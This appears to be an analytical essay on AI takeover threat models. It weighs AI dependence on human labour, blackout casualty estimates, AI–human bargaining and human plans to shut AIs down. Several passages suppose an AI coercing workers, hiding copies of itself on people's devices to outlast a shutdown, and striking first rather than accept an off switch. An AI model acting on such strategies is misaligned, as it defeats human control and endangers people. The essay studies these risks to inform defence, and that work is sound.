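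An AI may not need people to surrender in order to take over. People who are willing to die fighting an attacker can still lose if they cannot communicate, move fuel or assemble a force. Adapting to the attacks does not prevent a takeover if it only keeps people alive, because a village that has learned to live without electricity is no threat to a data centre on another continent.

This reply is correct about will, but it doesn't show that attacks on infrastructure would incapacitate anyone. Iraq's government put down an uprising across the south of the country within weeks of losing almost 90 percent of its generating capacity. Iran fired missiles about three hours after the strikes that killed its leader, and kept fighting through an almost total internet blackout. Bombing came close to incapacitating Germany in 1945, but only after the Allies had won control of the air and could hit the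 same plants repeatedly. An AI would have to do the same to every major country, or use something faster than a blackout. That may be why the scenarios rely so heavily on disease and on control of other people's weapons.

The sceptic's point about occupying forces may also stop being true. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes a later stage at which every country relies on a fully automated military, and thinks AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to. They would already control the armed forces, so they would have no reason to wreck the power grid.

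### How much an AI still needs people

An essay from the research group AI Impacts raises a different objection, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of a conflict as deadly as everybody on Earth falling "over dead within the same second". It argues that an AI would destroy itself if it killed the people who run the power stations that supply it, replace the parts that break and make its chips. It estimates that advanced chips last five to seven years. Making new ones takes a global supply chain, and much of the necessary skill exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

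An AI might work out how to do all this alone, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the people it needs to help, but they are numerous and live in many countries. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it survives.

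One reader objected that the AI Impacts essay contains no serious attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so omits obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could make its chips last longer by running only a tenth of them at a time. A stock that lasts six years in constant use would then last 60, provided idle chips don't decay. The AI could use that time to learn to make more chips. But it would also need working robots, power equipment and spare parts throughout, and those wear out too. With a tenth of its computing power, it would solve problems more slowly.

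Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. In January 2026 she thought AI might reach self-sufficiency within five years and was more likely than not to reach it within ten. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion from the first half of 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

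Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Factories were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thought poor control software limited them more than poor hardware did. Lee pointed to clumsy hands, short battery life and frequent repairs. If factories made 10,000 humanoids in one year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 20 million in total after eleven years. That is roughly the scale of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs, so her forecast doesn't require impossible growth. But if each robot worked for only a week before an elbow motor failed, as in Lee's example, most would be waiting for repair.

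Cotra and Lee both named evidence that would change their minds. Google DeepMind had released videos in 2025 of general-purpose robots coping with small changes around them, and Cotra said she would expect a later date if that technology stagnated over the next few years. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. He expects companies instead to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with simpler machines and hire a person for the rest. If 20 million people did the work that AI depends on and machines took over 99 percent of it, the AI would still need about 200,000 people, in places as far apart as Chilean mines and Taiwanese chip plants, and would probably cause its own shutdown if it killed everyone.

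The need for human labour protects people from extinction much better than from takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by giving orders through earpieces to workers wearing cameras, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

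The number of people an AI would need matters because the wartime record is about coercing whole societies. If an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it could look for volunteers, pay well, or threaten individuals and their families. The endurance of London or Kyiv under bombing would be very little evidence about whether that would work.

### How many people a long blackout would kill

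The most often repeated estimate is that losing the national grid for a year would kill 90 percent of Americans. One source is a July 2008 House Armed Services Committee hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power equipment. In the transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett describes an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of the population is dead a year after such an attack. He asks William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the threat, whether this is realistic.

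Graham answered that "we think that is in the correct range", but added that nobody had experience of such a loss. He reasoned that the remaining 10 percent would be 30 million people, about as many as a basically rural economy could support. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, so the figure is plausible for a country that had lost everything it had built since then. But the estimate assumes that Americans would repair almost nothing and get almost no help. It is also an estimate of how many people could live without modern industry, not of how many would die within a year.

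Later witnesses gave the figure more authority than it deserved. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, cited the commission's 2008 report when he told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the share of people who would die, two-thirds and 90 percent. According to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, said its estimate for a blackout of more than a year was "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", but then said that most Americans would die. Thirty million deaths would have been about a tenth of the population at the time, so these statements range from roughly a tenth of the population to nine-tenths. A review, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), found no published model behind the 90 percent figure and could not confirm a primary source for it.

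Puerto Rico offers some evidence of how deadly a long blackout can be. Between Hurricane Maria in September 2017 and the end of that year, households there went without electricity for an average of 84 days. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* (2018) reports an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the hurricane, or about one in every 1,100 residents. The same rate across the whole United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, but ships and aircraft also brought in food, fuel and repair crews from places that still had power. A nationwide blackout could be far deadlier because much less help would be available and it might last much longer.

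How long the outage lasted would depend mainly on the large transformers. According to the 2019 review, a new one takes 12 to 24 months to arrive from an American factory and nearly three years from abroad. But experts disagree about how many would need replacing. The review describes three studies of how the slowest part of an electromagnetic pulse would affect the grid. One predicted little damage, another predicted the loss of a few scattered transformers, and the third predicted the collapse of the entire grid.

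A year without power across a continent would probably kill millions, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise number. Even if the 90 percent figure were right, some 30 million Americans would survive. Deaths on that scale would include most of the workers who run power stations and data centres, so an AI that still needed them would badly harm itself by attacking.

### Fighting without outside help

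Outside help was one of the main reasons some past societies held out, and an attack on the whole world would remove it. Soviet factories supplied North Vietnam, and Ukraine has received transformers from countries that Russia is not bombing. If every country lost power at once, nobody could spare equipment or repair crews. Governments would also lose the hope of rescue, which may have mattered as much to Churchill's ministers in 1940 as the supplies did.

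Help might still come from other AI systems, if some remained under human control or had different aims from the attacker's. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would save people, because he assumes the AIs would cooperate against humans. Thompson considers the opposite case, in which rival AIs compete for human workers and treat them better to keep them from leaving. Whether AIs would cooperate or compete may matter more than anything in the record of bombing.

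Past attackers also grew tired of their wars, as the United States did in Vietnam. An AI would not face elections, and it might be willing to wait for decades. It would still be under time pressure, because its chips wear out and its developers might replace it with a newer model. Unless it had already secured a base, its computers would also be within reach of the people it was attacking, unlike the Soviet factories that armed North Vietnam, which the United States did not bomb.

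### Bargaining between AIs and humans

If people and AIs could seriously harm each other, both would have reason to make a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to this case. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each side more than 40.

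The deal is no longer possible if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs because they have never fought before, tests of AI ability are weak evidence of how AIs would perform in a war, and people may assume that a machine could never beat them.

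A deal may also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 percent within a year. After that, people could expect only 8 from a war, so the AI could leave them little more than that, whatever it had promised earlier. People who foresee this might prefer to fight now, when they can expect 40. The AI might foresee their attack and strike first. An agreement about an off switch has the same problem, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it.

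Wars between states often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so an agreement to spare cities would protect only one side. He suggests giving AIs territory, measuring their abilities better and capping how fast those abilities grow. These ideas apply to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, because a vastly stronger AI would have little or no reason to bargain.

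These difficulties make both peace and submission less likely. People who doubted that an AI would keep its word would have little reason to give in, however bad the blackout became. Their refusal would stop an AI that needed their obedience, but not one that had already made them unable to resist.

### Cutting off an AI's power

People could also attack the infrastructure an AI depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes escalating steps for stopping an AI that is working against human control. Engineers would first isolate the system or shut down a single data centre. If that failed, governments could cut networks, close groups of data centres and, as a last resort, shut down electricity generation and industrial production. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten similar sabotage, including missile strikes on data centres, to stop rivals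 from building dangerously powerful AI.

These attacks on an AI's power supply would be brute force, since they would work whether or not the AI gave in. An AI is in one way more vulnerable to a blackout than a city, because a computer stops as soon as its backup power runs out, while people in Kyiv can live for hours or days without electricity. But an AI could prepare by hiding copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when the power returned. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that people would have to find and remove every copy before they reconnected anything.

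The last of these steps, a widespread shutdown, would also do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care, and would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control permanently. Leaders might hesitate too long, especially if they weren't certain that the AI was dangerous. Stocks of food and medicine and backup power for hospitals would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time. These preparations might also make an AI less confident that a takeover would succeed.
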